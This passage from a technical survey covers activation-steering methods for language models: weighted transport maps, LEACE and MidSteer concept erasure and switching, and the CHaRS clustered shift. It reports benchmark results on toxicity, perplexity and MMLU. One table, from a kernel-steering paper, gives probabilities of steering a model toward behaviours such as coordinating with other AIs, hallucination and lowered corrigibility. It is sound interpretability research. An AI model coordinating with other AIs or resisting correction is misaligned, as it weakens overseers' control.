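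The final step turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how unequal the weights are, from full weight on one example to equal weights for all. Transport then works as before, except that a target value with a larger weight receives a larger share of the source values. Suppose the target values are 1, 3 and 5 with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, and the source has four values. The lowest two source values go to 1, the next to 3 and the highest to 5. When the aim is to remove a concept, the weights apply to the source examples instead.

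Dixon and colleagues added these weights to both Linear-AcT and LinEAS. For toxicity, they trained on 2,000 texts per side and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge.

| Model | Steering | Toxic, RTP | Toxic, TET | WikiText perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 10.7% | 21.9% | 32.3 | 55.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.6% | 9.8% | 32.4 | 52.4% |
| | weighted Linear-AcT | 1.6% | 5.9% | 51.6 | 43.8% |
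| | LinEAS | 4.1% | 8.3% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| | weighted LinEAS | 3.4% | 7.3% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 12.3% | 22.4% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| | Linear-AcT | 7.1% | 19.3% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
| | weighted Linear-AcT | 6.4% | 19.5% | 34.7 | 27.6% |
| | LinEAS | 4.7% | 11.5% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| | weighted LinEAS | 3.9% | 9.7% | 25.1 | 55.4% |

Weighting improved LinEAS slightly with almost no drawback. With about 1,000 prompts, differences of a percentage point could be chance, but all four differences are in the same direction. The improvement was larger in a test based on Jigsaw, which also supplied the training texts. Weighting reduced LinEAS's toxicity score in that test from 0.095 to 0.018 on Gemma and from 0.101 to 0.052 on Llama. Weighted Linear-AcT is much less attractive because it halved Llama's MMLU accuracy and removed hardly more toxicity than the unweighted version.

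The costs were higher for adding concepts. These figures are averages over the seven concepts from the AcT experiments:

| Steering | Gemma: concept present | Gemma: MMLU | Llama: concept present | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 54.9% | 4% | 55.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 71% | 46.6% | 25% | 43.1% |
| Weighted Linear-AcT | 72% | 26.7% | 3% | 28.9% |
| LinEAS | 54% | 49.9% | 29% | 49.7% |
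| Weighted LinEAS | 58% | 48.9% | 42% | 41.0% |

On Llama, weighted LinEAS produced the concept more often than the unweighted version, but MMLU accuracy was almost 9 points lower and WikiText perplexity rose from 45 to 150. Weighted Linear-AcT made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 185,000. Here weighting looks much like stronger steering. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the methods at equal perplexity or accuracy, which would be needed to tell whether weighting makes the map better or just stronger.

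Unequal weights probably cause the damage by effectively leaving fewer examples to fit. In the middle layers, weighting a sample of 1,000 comments was equivalent to using only 10 to 100 of them. If the most heavily weighted examples also resemble one another, the target is narrower than the real range of texts about the concept, and the fitted multipliers reduce the spread of the activations to match.

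Leaving the first and last layers unsteered reduced the damage, but often weakened the effect too. When weighted Linear-AcT was used to reduce toxicity in Llama, this change raised MMLU accuracy from 27.6% to 52.4%, but also raised toxicity on RTP from 6.4% to 9.4%. When Dixon and colleagues used weighted LinEAS to add concepts to Llama's stories, leaving these layers unsteered lowered the share of stories with the concept from 42% to 9%.

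With 32 training pairs, weighting raised Linear-AcT's accuracy on the multiple-choice truthfulness questions from 24.5% to 27.8% on Gemma and from 27.4% to 30.1% on Llama. With 1,024 pairs, weighting made almost no difference on Gemma (25.5% against 25.6%) and lowered accuracy on Llama from 28.4% to 26.4%. On a second measure, the share of probability that the model gives to true answers, weighted Linear-AcT remained ahead on both models. LinEAS barely improved truthfulness in these tests, with or without weights. Dixon and colleagues report no perplexity or MMLU accuracy for truthfulness, so the side effects there are unknown.

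Influence scores also take a lot of compute, since they require a gradient for every example. A score that needs less compute would measure how far each example's activation lies along the difference of means between the two kinds of ending. The two scores ranked toxic comments quite differently, with a correlation of 0.32, but Dixon and colleagues didn't steer with the second score, so it might work just as well. There is some reason for caution about influence scores for toxicity in particular, because Coalson, Bae and colleagues found in *IF-GUIDE* that standard influence functions were ineffective at identifying harmful records in a model's training data. They had to adapt the functions to score individual tokens.

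## Affine maps that disturb as little as possible: LEACE and MidSteer

MiMiC, AcT and LinEAS fit a map to two sets of texts, and the map reproduces any differences between the sets that the method can measure. If the toxic comments come from one website and the ordinary ones from another, the map also reproduces differences between the websites. A narrower approach targets only the part of an activation that is linearly related to a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and changes the rest as little as possible. It grew out of concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from activations, for example to stop a classifier from using a person's gender.

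### Linear guardedness

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that activations linearly guard a label if no linear predictor of the label can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss function. They prove that this is equivalent to each of two conditions that are easier to check. The first, familiar from mean matching, is that all classes have the same mean activation. The second is that every activation coordinate has zero covariance with the label.

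Equal class means are enough because a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. With a convex loss, the average loss over the class can't be lower than the loss at that average output. If the means are all equal, the average output is the same for every class, so the predictor can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting a constant predictor slightly along the difference lowers its cross-entropy loss.

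For a label that is 1 for a share p of the activations and 0 for the rest, the covariance between activation and label is a vector

c = p(1 − p)v

where v is the difference of means. So c points in the DiM direction, and erasing the concept linearly means removing the gap between the means. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind LEACE, also argues in a blog post that edits along this direction are optimal in the worst case.

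As with mean matching, nonlinear classifiers may still recover a guarded label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative when judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples.

### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Many affine maps bring the covariance with the label to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves activations the least on average. Write μ and S for the mean and covariance of all activations together, with and without the concept. LEACE then works in three steps:

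1. Subtract μ and multiply by S^(−1/2). This is called whitening, because the result has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the component of the whitened activation along the whitened label vector, S^(−1/2)c.
3. Multiply this component by S^(1/2) to undo the whitening, and subtract it from the original activation.

(The LEACE and MidSteer papers write W for the whitening matrix S^(−1/2), not for the matrix of the finished map.) With a single label, the steps reduce to

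x → x − r(x)c

r(x) = cᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

The number r(x) is a linear estimate of how strongly the activation expresses the concept, and it sets how far the activation moves along the DiM direction. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map is optimal for every distance measure that comes from an inner product, including those that weight some directions more than others.

Their small example shows why whitening matters. It has four equally common activations, each with two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 and is independent of the label, which is also 1 or −1. The second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. Only the second coordinate covaries with the label, so c = (0, 1). Projecting out this direction sets the second coordinate to 0, which erases the label and moves activations by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE also uses the correlation between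 the coordinates. Its r(x) is the second coordinate minus the first, which equals the label exactly. Subtracting r(x) from the second coordinate leaves it equal to the first, and the average squared distance moved is 1.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar difference in language models. They erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, using either LEACE or SAL, an earlier method that projects without adjusting for correlations. Prediction loss in LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Guessing each token from its overall frequency gives 2.90, so with SAL the model predicted worse than if it had ignored the context. SAL also lacks a constant term, so its failure to adjust for correlations may not explain the whole gap. On Pythia-12B, even LEACE (3.20) did worse than guessing from frequencies (2.66).

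LEACE can also lengthen individual activations, as in the example, where (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). At some layers of some models, the activations grew until the output was no longer a valid number, and Belrose and colleagues had to mix in some of the plain projection to prevent this.

LEACE needs a matrix only because it edits activations without their labels. If the labels were known, the smallest edit that linearly erases the concept would shift each class by a fixed vector. It would subtract (1 − p)v from every activation with the concept and add pv to every activation without it, where v is the difference between the class means and p is the fraction of activations with the concept. EleutherAI makes this connection to difference-in-means (DiM) in another post. Without labels, the edit has to rely on an estimate of the label from the activation, which can also remove variation within each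 class. For example, if two equally common classes have means of 1 and −1 in a single dimension and a standard deviation of 1 each, the labelled edit moves both means to 0 and keeps the spread, while LEACE sends every activation to 0.

### From erasing to switching

Singh and colleagues note that erasing a concept doesn't steer the activations towards another one. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, ICML, 2026) extends the mathematics of LEACE to this kind of steering.

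They start from a common way of removing a concept, which projects out the steering vector:

x → x − ⟨x, s⟩s

where s is the DiM vector rescaled to length 1 and ⟨x, s⟩ is the component of x along it. If the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, then S is the identity and this is exactly LEACE. Subtracting the component twice instead of once reflects the activation across the plane perpendicular to s, so that "concept present" becomes "concept absent" and the other way round.

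LEACE-Switch is the reflection that allows for correlations. It reverses the covariance with the label instead of setting it to zero, again with the least movement, and the solution is x → x − 2r(x)c. In the four-activation example, the two reflections give:

| Activation | Label | After plain reflection | After LEACE-Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
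| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) |

The plain reflection and LEACE-Switch both swap the class means. But the plain reflection leaves two activations unchanged and moves the other two to points where the data has no activations, because it turns a positive correlation between the coordinates into a negative one. LEACE-Switch moves each activation to the one with the same first coordinate and the opposite label. In general, LEACE-Switch preserves the overall mean and covariance.

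A mean shift of (0, −2) would also move the two activations with label 1 to the right places. It would be wrong only for the other two, which need no steering if the aim is to change 1 to −1. LEACE-Switch has a similar problem, since it turns every −1 into a 1. It also assumes that the label divides the whole dataset into two groups, but most texts are about neither horses nor motorcycles.

MidSteer, short for minimal disturbance steering, gives each concept its own label. Write c₁ for the covariance between the activations and the source label, and c₂ for the covariance with the target label. MidSteer finds the affine map with the least movement for which

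covariance of the steered activation with the source label = c₂

In other words, the steered activations should relate to "horse" as the original ones related to "motorcycle". The solution for one pair of concepts is

x → x + λ r(x)(c₂ − c₁)

with r(x) computed from c₁, and λ = 1 for a full switch. If c₂ is zero, this is LEACE, and if c₂ = −c₁, it is LEACE-Switch. The method needs c₁ to be nonzero, i.e. the source concept must have some linear trace at the chosen layer.

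Written this way, MidSteer is close to adding a fixed vector, even though it uses a matrix. It moves every activation along the same line, and only the distance and sign vary. When both concepts are equally common and λ = 1, the source activations move on average by the difference between the two concepts' means, as in DiM.

How far other activations move depends on how rare the source concept is. Suppose horses and motorcycles each make up 1% of the data, and r(x) identifies horses perfectly. Each horse activation then moves by the full gap between the means, and everything else moves by 1/99 of the gap in the opposite direction. If horses and motorcycles each made up half the data, the motorcycles would move by the full gap in the opposite direction, which is the two-way swap again. MidSteer therefore needs a large sample of general text to steer in one direction only.

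Gaintseva and colleagues estimated S from 50,000 general prompts and the concept vectors from 1,000 prompts. They computed S only once per model, which took under 30 minutes for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In a test on Llama-2, using more than 5,000 prompts to estimate S brought little benefit. Reusing S is a practical advantage over MiMiC, which must estimate separate covariances from the source and target texts, even when there are few of them. As with AcT, the finished map can be merged into the model's weights.

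### Turning horses into motorcycles in images

Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer with LEACE-Switch and with plain reflection, which they call vanilla steering. None of the baselines adds a fixed vector, so the experiments can't show whether MidSteer improves on DiM.

One experiment on SDXL steered from horses to motorcycles and generated pictures of both, and of animals and people that should have stayed the same. CLIP scores measure how well the pictures match a word. FID measures how much a set of pictures differs from the unsteered ones, so lower is better for anything that should stay the same.

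| Steering | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: FID | Cow prompts: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Plain reflection, λ = 2 | 52.1 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch, λ = 2 | 51.2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer, λ = 1 | 51.2 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

These strengths are the full switch for each method. All three turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles unchanged. LEACE-Switch did almost as well as MidSteer on cows, so whitening accounts for most of the improvement there. At twice the full switch, MidSteer affected cows about as much as LEACE-Switch did. Some cows turned into motorcycles, and the score for cows fell from 72.7 to 65.9 with MidSteer and to 64.6 with LEACE-Switch.

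The results were more mixed when Gaintseva and colleagues steered a second image generator, SANA, from violence to peace. MidSteer at λ = 2 and plain reflection at λ = 4 had nearly the same effect on violent prompts. MidSteer changed pictures of peace much less (an FID of 59, against 165 for reflection). It also changed pictures of calm and nature less, but pictures of anger and sadness more (96 against 69 for anger, and 80 against 72 for sadness).

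### Switching concepts in text

The language experiments covered Llama-2-7B-chat and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with edits to the attention output of every layer. The prompts asked for such things as a story about a dog or advice on choosing a good one. A second model scored the presence of each concept from 0 to 10. These are the scores that GPT-4o-mini gave Llama-2 for the switch from dogs to cats:

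| Steering | λ | Dog prompts: dog | Dog prompts: cat | Cat prompts: cat | Wolf prompts: wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Plain reflection | 2 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| | 3 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| | 3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| | 2 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| | 3 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
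| | 5 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

At λ = 3 MidSteer replaced dogs with cats, kept the cats and barely changed the wolves. Neither of the other methods did all three at any strength. At λ = 5 MidSteer also turned many of the wolves into cats. The switch from chihuahuas to muffins shows the same pattern. At λ = 5 the dog score for answers about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and muffins began to appear in those answers.

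In theory, λ = 1 should produce a full switch, but at this strength the text about dogs was still about dogs. The same happened with horses and chihuahuas, and on both Qwen models, possibly because the maps edit only the attention outputs, so information about dogs that reaches later layers by another route is unchanged. The right strength also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, answers to dog prompts still scored 4.3 for dogs at λ = 5, according to a different judge, Llama-3.1-8B.

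MidSteer and plain reflection look about equal at switching dogs to cats on Qwen2.5-7B, although Gaintseva and colleagues report that MidSteer is clearly better in every case. Reflection at λ = 2 lowered the dog score to 3.2 and raised the cat score to 7.5, while MidSteer at λ = 5 lowered the dog score to 4.3 and raised the cat score to 8.3. On prompts about cats, the cat score was 7.8 with reflection and 8.5 with MidSteer. On prompts about wolves, the wolf score was 7.6 with reflection and 7.8 with MidSteer.

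A switched text may differ from what the model would have written if asked about the target directly. Asked for a story about a horse, the steered Qwen2.5-14B wrote about plains where "there thrived a community of motorcycles and cars". The unsteered model, asked to write about a motorcycle, described an old Kawasaki in San Francisco. MidSteer keeps much of the original setting because it aims to change as little as possible, so whether the steered story is faithful depends on whether the setting should have changed too.

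Results were weaker for abstract concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues steered from toxicity to helpfulness and used a classifier to score continuations of toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. On Llama-2, MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.309 at λ = 3 and 0.281 at λ = 5, but the score was 0.330 at an intermediate strength. Plain reflection had no useful effect on Llama-2 at any strength. On Qwen2.5-14B, where the unsteered score was 0.265, scores ranged from 0.245 to 0.284 with MidSteer and from 0.239 to 0.268 with plain reflection, so MidSteer had no advantage. Helpfulness didn't rise on either model, so at best MidSteer reduced toxicity without replacing it with helpfulness.

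### Erasing a concept from text

Erasure directly tests LEACE's guarantee, since λ = 1 should remove all linear information about the concept from the edited activations. On Llama-2, λ = 1 lowered the score for horses only from 8.6 to 8.5. Raising λ to 3 lowered it to 0.2, but the score for legislators, in answers to questions about legislators, also fell from 8.4 to 4.6. Erasure worked much better on Qwen2.5-7B, where λ = 3 lowered the horse score from 8.7 to 0.6 while all the unrelated concepts stayed at 8.3 or higher.

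So guarding a label at the attention outputs doesn't guarantee that the concept disappears from the text. At λ = 3, LEACE no longer guards the label, because it reverses the covariance and doubles its size, which a linear classifier could easily detect.

Belrose and colleagues found a related limit when they erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. The profession classifier's gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. Singh and colleagues also trained their classifier after the edit, which probably explains why LEACE had so little effect in their experiment.

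### Matching a distribution or changing its relation to a label

The two aims lead to different results when source and target differ in spread. Suppose one coordinate tracks text length and has the same mean everywhere, but its standard deviation is twice as large in the source because those texts come from a more varied website. The coordinate has no covariance with either label, so MidSteer doesn't change it. A coordinate-wise transport map halves its deviations from the mean, and so does MiMiC if the coordinate is uncorrelated with the others. If length is unrelated to the property, this change is a side effect.

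But sometimes the spread of the activations is part of the property. If activations vary less for texts about football than for other texts, a map that matches the distribution reproduces this smaller spread, while MidSteer is not designed to. In the earlier example of the round cloud and the ellipse, the label has zero covariance with every coordinate. LEACE therefore changes nothing and MidSteer has no source direction to use, but MiMiC turns one cloud into the other.

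Covariance matching is more faithful when the two sets of texts differ only in the wanted property, that property affects the spread of activations, and there are enough texts to measure the spread. If the sets also differ in irrelevant ways, or if one of them is small, changing only how activations relate to the label should do less damage. This argument rests on the mathematics, since Gaintseva and colleagues didn't run MiMiC or AcT.

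Accidental differences in the means remain a problem for both approaches. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women, erasing gender with LEACE also removes part of what the model represents about nursing. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a constraint that keeps the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as profession, unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* instead considers guarding the concept separately within each class of the task, which would mean equalising the representations of male and female nurses, of male and female surgeons, and so on. Both remedies require knowing in advance which accidental difference to look for and having labels for it.

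## Different shifts for different clusters: CHaRS and an independent test of it

DiM and MidSteer both move every activation along a single line. But toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people, and each kind's activations may differ from those of ordinary text in their own way. CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering) therefore sorts activations into clusters and gives each cluster its own shift. Abdullaev and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026.

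### From one Gaussian to several

The affine map that matches means and covariances is the optimal transport map when source and target are both Gaussian. Abdullaev and colleagues instead model each as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. There is no general formula for the optimal transport map between two mixtures, but restricting the transport plans to Gaussian mixtures makes the problem manageable by splitting it into two levels. At the upper level, πᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that goes from source component i to target component j. At the lower level, the affine map Tᵢⱼ between those two Gaussians moves that mass. The transport cost for each pair is the squared Wasserstein distance between its two Gaussians, which has a formula.

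A source component can send its mass to several target components, which gives an activation several possible destinations. Steering needs a single one. Barycentric projection takes the average of the destinations, weighted by mass:

T(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i | x) (πᵢⱼ / pᵢ) Tᵢⱼ(x)

where pᵢ is the share of the source that belongs to component i, and P(i | x) is the probability that x came from that component. Averaging has a drawback. If half of a component's mass goes to a target component at −1 and half to one at 1, the average destination is 0, where the target may have no activations at all.

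### From affine maps to translations

In theory, every component needs its own full covariance. To avoid estimating these, Abdullaev and colleagues assume that paired clusters have the same covariance, which turns every Tᵢⱼ into a translation. The method they actually run has four steps:

1. Split the source activations into k clusters with k-means, which groups points around k centres, and do the same for the target. Record each cluster's mean and its size as a share of all the activations.
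2. Find a transport plan between the two sets of clusters. The cost of each pair is the squared distance between its means.
3. For each source cluster i, average the target means it sends mass to and subtract its own mean. This gives the cluster's displacement Dᵢ.
4. During generation, add a mixture of the displacements to each activation, with more weight on nearby clusters.

The steering rule is then

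x → x + λ Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Dᵢ

CHaRS is equivalent to DiM when there is one cluster on each side. With more clusters, it can change the shape of the whole distribution, but only by shifting its parts differently, since it uses no matrix to stretch or rotate them. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own variance for each coordinate, but this didn't improve steering, possibly because they had too few samples to estimate the variances.

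The plan in the second step minimises

Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the cost. Every source cluster must send out exactly its size, and every target cluster must receive exactly its size. The second sum is smaller when the mass is more spread out, so ε sets how blurred the plan is. With a small ε, each cluster sends its mass to one or two nearby clusters. With a very large ε, each cluster spreads its mass over all target clusters in proportion to their sizes. This is an entropic plan, and Sinkhorn's algorithm computes it quickly. It starts with the table exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), rescales the rows until they have the right sums, does the same for the columns, and repeats until both are right.

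The weights in the fourth step stand in for the probabilities P(i | x). In the released code they are

wᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ exp(−|x − aᵢ|² / (σh))

rescaled to add up to 1. Here aᵢ is the mean of source cluster i, and h is the median of the squared distances from x to the cluster means. The bandwidth σ is 1 in the code, and a smaller value would favour the nearest clusters more strongly.

*IDEEA* (2026) applies a simpler version of the same idea to single attention heads. It pairs source and target clusters one to one, and one of its two variants steers each activation along the direction assigned to its nearest cluster. Abdullaev and colleagues also have a variant of CHaRS, called CHaRS-PCT, which keeps only the main directions in which the displacements differ. With k clusters on each side, there are at most 2k − 2 such directions, however many coordinates an activation has. CHaRS adds little to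 the running time. On harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B processed 5,487 tokens per second with CHaRS and 5,493 with a fixed vector.

### Results on toxicity and image styles

For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues followed the AcT experiments, fitting maps at every layer in order and testing on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | Output perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
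|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | none | 2.93% | 14.40 | 6.24 | 53.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 6.27 | 51.8% |
| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 6.25 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 4.80% | 9.17 | 5.86 | 65.5% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 5.62 | 64.6% |
| | CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 5.68 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 3.43% | 10.13 | 6.64 | 74.3% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 6.54 | 73.7% |
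| | CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 6.42 | 73.4% |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all three models, though on Gemma the difference is within the variation between runs. CHaRS-PCT did about as well. Abdullaev and colleagues write that neither method harms general ability relative to Linear-AcT or the unsteered model, but their figures don't quite support this. CHaRS raised Wikipedia perplexity by two to four and a half times as much as Linear-AcT did, and it lowered MMLU accuracy slightly more on every model. These changes are small in absolute terms, but one would also expect Linear-AcT to reduce toxicity more and harm general ability more if it were applied at a greater strength.

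The table also doesn't include a fixed-vector baseline. In Skifstad and colleagues' rerun, Mean-AcT beat Linear-AcT on two of these models, so a method can beat Linear-AcT without beating a mean shift.

For images, Abdullaev and colleagues steered FLUX.1 Dev towards a cyberpunk style, using 512 captions with and without style tags. CHaRS had its strongest effect at λ = 0.8, while similarity to the original caption stayed steady. Linear-AcT needed a higher strength, at which similarity fell. In a study where 44 people compared pairs of images, participants preferred CHaRS for cyberpunk only 54% of the time on style and 60% on faithfulness to the caption. For a sketch style, the figures were 79% and 63%. In one cyberpunk picture, cars replaced the horses in the caption. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as keeping the meaning because both are means of transport, but it is a side effect for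 a user who wants horses.

In the experiments on refusals, benchmark losses were about as large with CHaRS as with a fixed vector.

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison with a fixed vector on other behaviours. They used CAA's multiple-choice questions on Gemma-2-9B-it, with a system prompt telling the model not to show the behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last column is for their new method, which moves each activation towards nearby target examples and away from nearby source examples.

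| Behaviour | Unsteered | Fixed vector | CHaRS | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 38.8% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 58.5% |

CHaRS beat the fixed vector on two behaviours and lost to it on two, and it hardly worked on hallucination. No method had much effect on sycophancy or survival instinct. The kernel method's lead suggests that adapting the shift to the activation can help, but this test didn't measure side effects.

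### Why the plan drops out of the average

Makarov asked what the transport plan adds to DiM and began with a short proof. Write pᵢ and aᵢ for the size and mean of source cluster i, and qⱼ and bⱼ for those of target cluster j. The displacement of a source cluster is

Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼbⱼ − aᵢ

Multiplying by pᵢ and adding up over the source clusters gives

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ πᵢⱼ) bⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = m′ − m

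The second step holds because each target cluster receives a total weight equal to its size. The third holds because the average of the cluster means, weighted by size, is the mean of all the activations. So the displacements, weighted by cluster size, average to the DiM vector under any plan.

For example, suppose 80% of the source activations are in a cluster at (0, 0) and 20% are in a cluster at (4, 0). The target has 60% at (0, 2) and 40% at (4, 6). The means are (0.8, 0) and (1.6, 3.6), so the DiM vector is (0.8, 3.6). The table compares the minimum-cost plan, an entropic plan with ε equal to the median cost (the default in the CHaRS code), and a completely blurred plan.

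| Plan | Large cluster sends to (0, 2) and (4, 6) | Displacement, large cluster | Displacement, small cluster | 0.8 × large + 0.2 × small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0.60 and 0.20 | (1, 3) | (0, 6) | (0.8, 3.6) |
| Entropic | 0.52 and 0.28 | (1.38, 3.38) | (−1.51, 4.49) | (0.8, 3.6) |
| Blurred | 0.48 and 0.32 | (1.6, 3.6) | (−2.4, 3.6) | (0.8, 3.6) |

The individual displacements differ a good deal between the plans, but the last column never changes.

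An activation doesn't necessarily receive this average, because it has weights of its own. The difference between its shift and the DiM vector is

Σᵢ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ) Dᵢ

A clustered map therefore applies the same plain mean shift as DiM to any activation whose weights equal the cluster sizes.

### The default weights stay close to the cluster sizes

For toxicity, the CHaRS code fits four clusters to activations averaged over whole texts, but it steers single tokens. A typical token is 1.8 to 3.6 times as far from the source mean as the two most distant clusters are from each other. Its distances to the four clusters are therefore nearly equal, and so are the exponential factors in its weights. Makarov found that the largest factor was typically only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest.

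In the two-cluster example, suppose an activation's squared distances to the source clusters are 100 and 110, and h is the smaller value, 100. The nearer cluster's factor is then exp(0.1), or about 1.11, times the other's, so the weights become 0.816 and 0.184 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. With the entropic plan, the activation moves by (0.84, 3.58), which differs from the DiM vector by 1.3% of the DiM vector's length. On Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, the average shift differed from DiM by 0.7% to 2.7%.

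Makarov then steered both models at the middle layer, with maps fitted to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw. The models continued 3,000 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, always choosing the most likely next token. Toxicity didn't differ significantly between CHaRS at its default settings and DiM fitted to the same text averages. At strength 2, about half of their continuations were identical word for word.

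### Eight equivalence tests

A test may find no significant difference only because there is too little data. An equivalence test checks whether the whole range of plausible differences lies within a margin fixed in advance. Makarov compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT this way, using the original CHaRS code and steering every layer, as in the CHaRS paper. The margins were 10% for toxicity and 2% for output perplexity. The figures show how much higher or lower each result was with CHaRS than with Mean-AcT, with 90% confidence intervals.

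| Model | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to 1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to 0.4) |
| | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to 3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 0.5 | 3.1% (−0.1 to 6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| | 1 | 1.2% (−3.1 to 5.7) | 0.2% (−0.6 to 0.9) |

All eight intervals lie inside the margins. This is strong evidence that CHaRS at its default settings is just a mean shift on these two models, especially because the proof and the measured weights explain why. CHaRS also showed no advantage over Linear-AcT, whereas Abdullaev and colleagues reported 21% less toxicity on Gemma2-2B.

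Makarov's test doesn't settle the matter for larger models, because he didn't run Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where CHaRS had its largest reported advantages over Linear-AcT. He also fitted each method only once, so the intervals leave out variation between fits. The set-ups may also differ. Steering every layer raised Gemma's perplexity on human-written text by 24–26%, compared with 1.5–7.2% in earlier papers, which used Wikipedia sentences instead.

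### A map that does depart from DiM

The proof also shows how to build a clustered map that doesn't reduce to DiM. Makarov fitted the clusters to single tokens, about 30,000 per side, so that the clusters lie where the steered activations are. He raised the number of clusters from 4 to 32, lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.1 so that nearby clusters dominate, and cut ε to a hundredth of the median cost. The bandwidth matters most. Lowering it from 10 to 0.1 made the shifts vary 71 to 90 times as much between tokens, whereas changing the number of clusters or ε over their whole ranges changed this variation by less than a factor of four.

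At strength 3, this token-level map left 37–39% less toxicity than DiM on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite, depending on the random start of the clustering. Little toxicity was left to remove, because DiM had already lowered the average toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite. The classifier rated 26 of 3,000 continuations toxic on Gemma, down from 50 with DiM, and 30 on Granite, down from 128. At strength 1, the two maps didn't differ significantly. The advantage at strength 3 also disappeared when Makarov steered Gemma at a layer a quarter of the way up the model instead of halfway, though it held at the other layers he tried.

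### Comparing fluency at matched toxicity

At equal strength, the token-level map produced less fluent text than DiM. On Granite at strength 3, the median perplexity of its output was 17% higher. But the token-level map also removed more toxicity, so Makarov ran DiM at strengths up to 6 and compared perplexity where DiM left as little toxicity as the token-level map. DiM needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match it, and DiM's output then had higher perplexity.

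| Map at strength 3 | Gemma: toxicity | Gemma: perplexity | Granite: toxicity | Granite: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS, default settings | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Token-level, 32 clusters | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Token-level, 4 clusters | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant map | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

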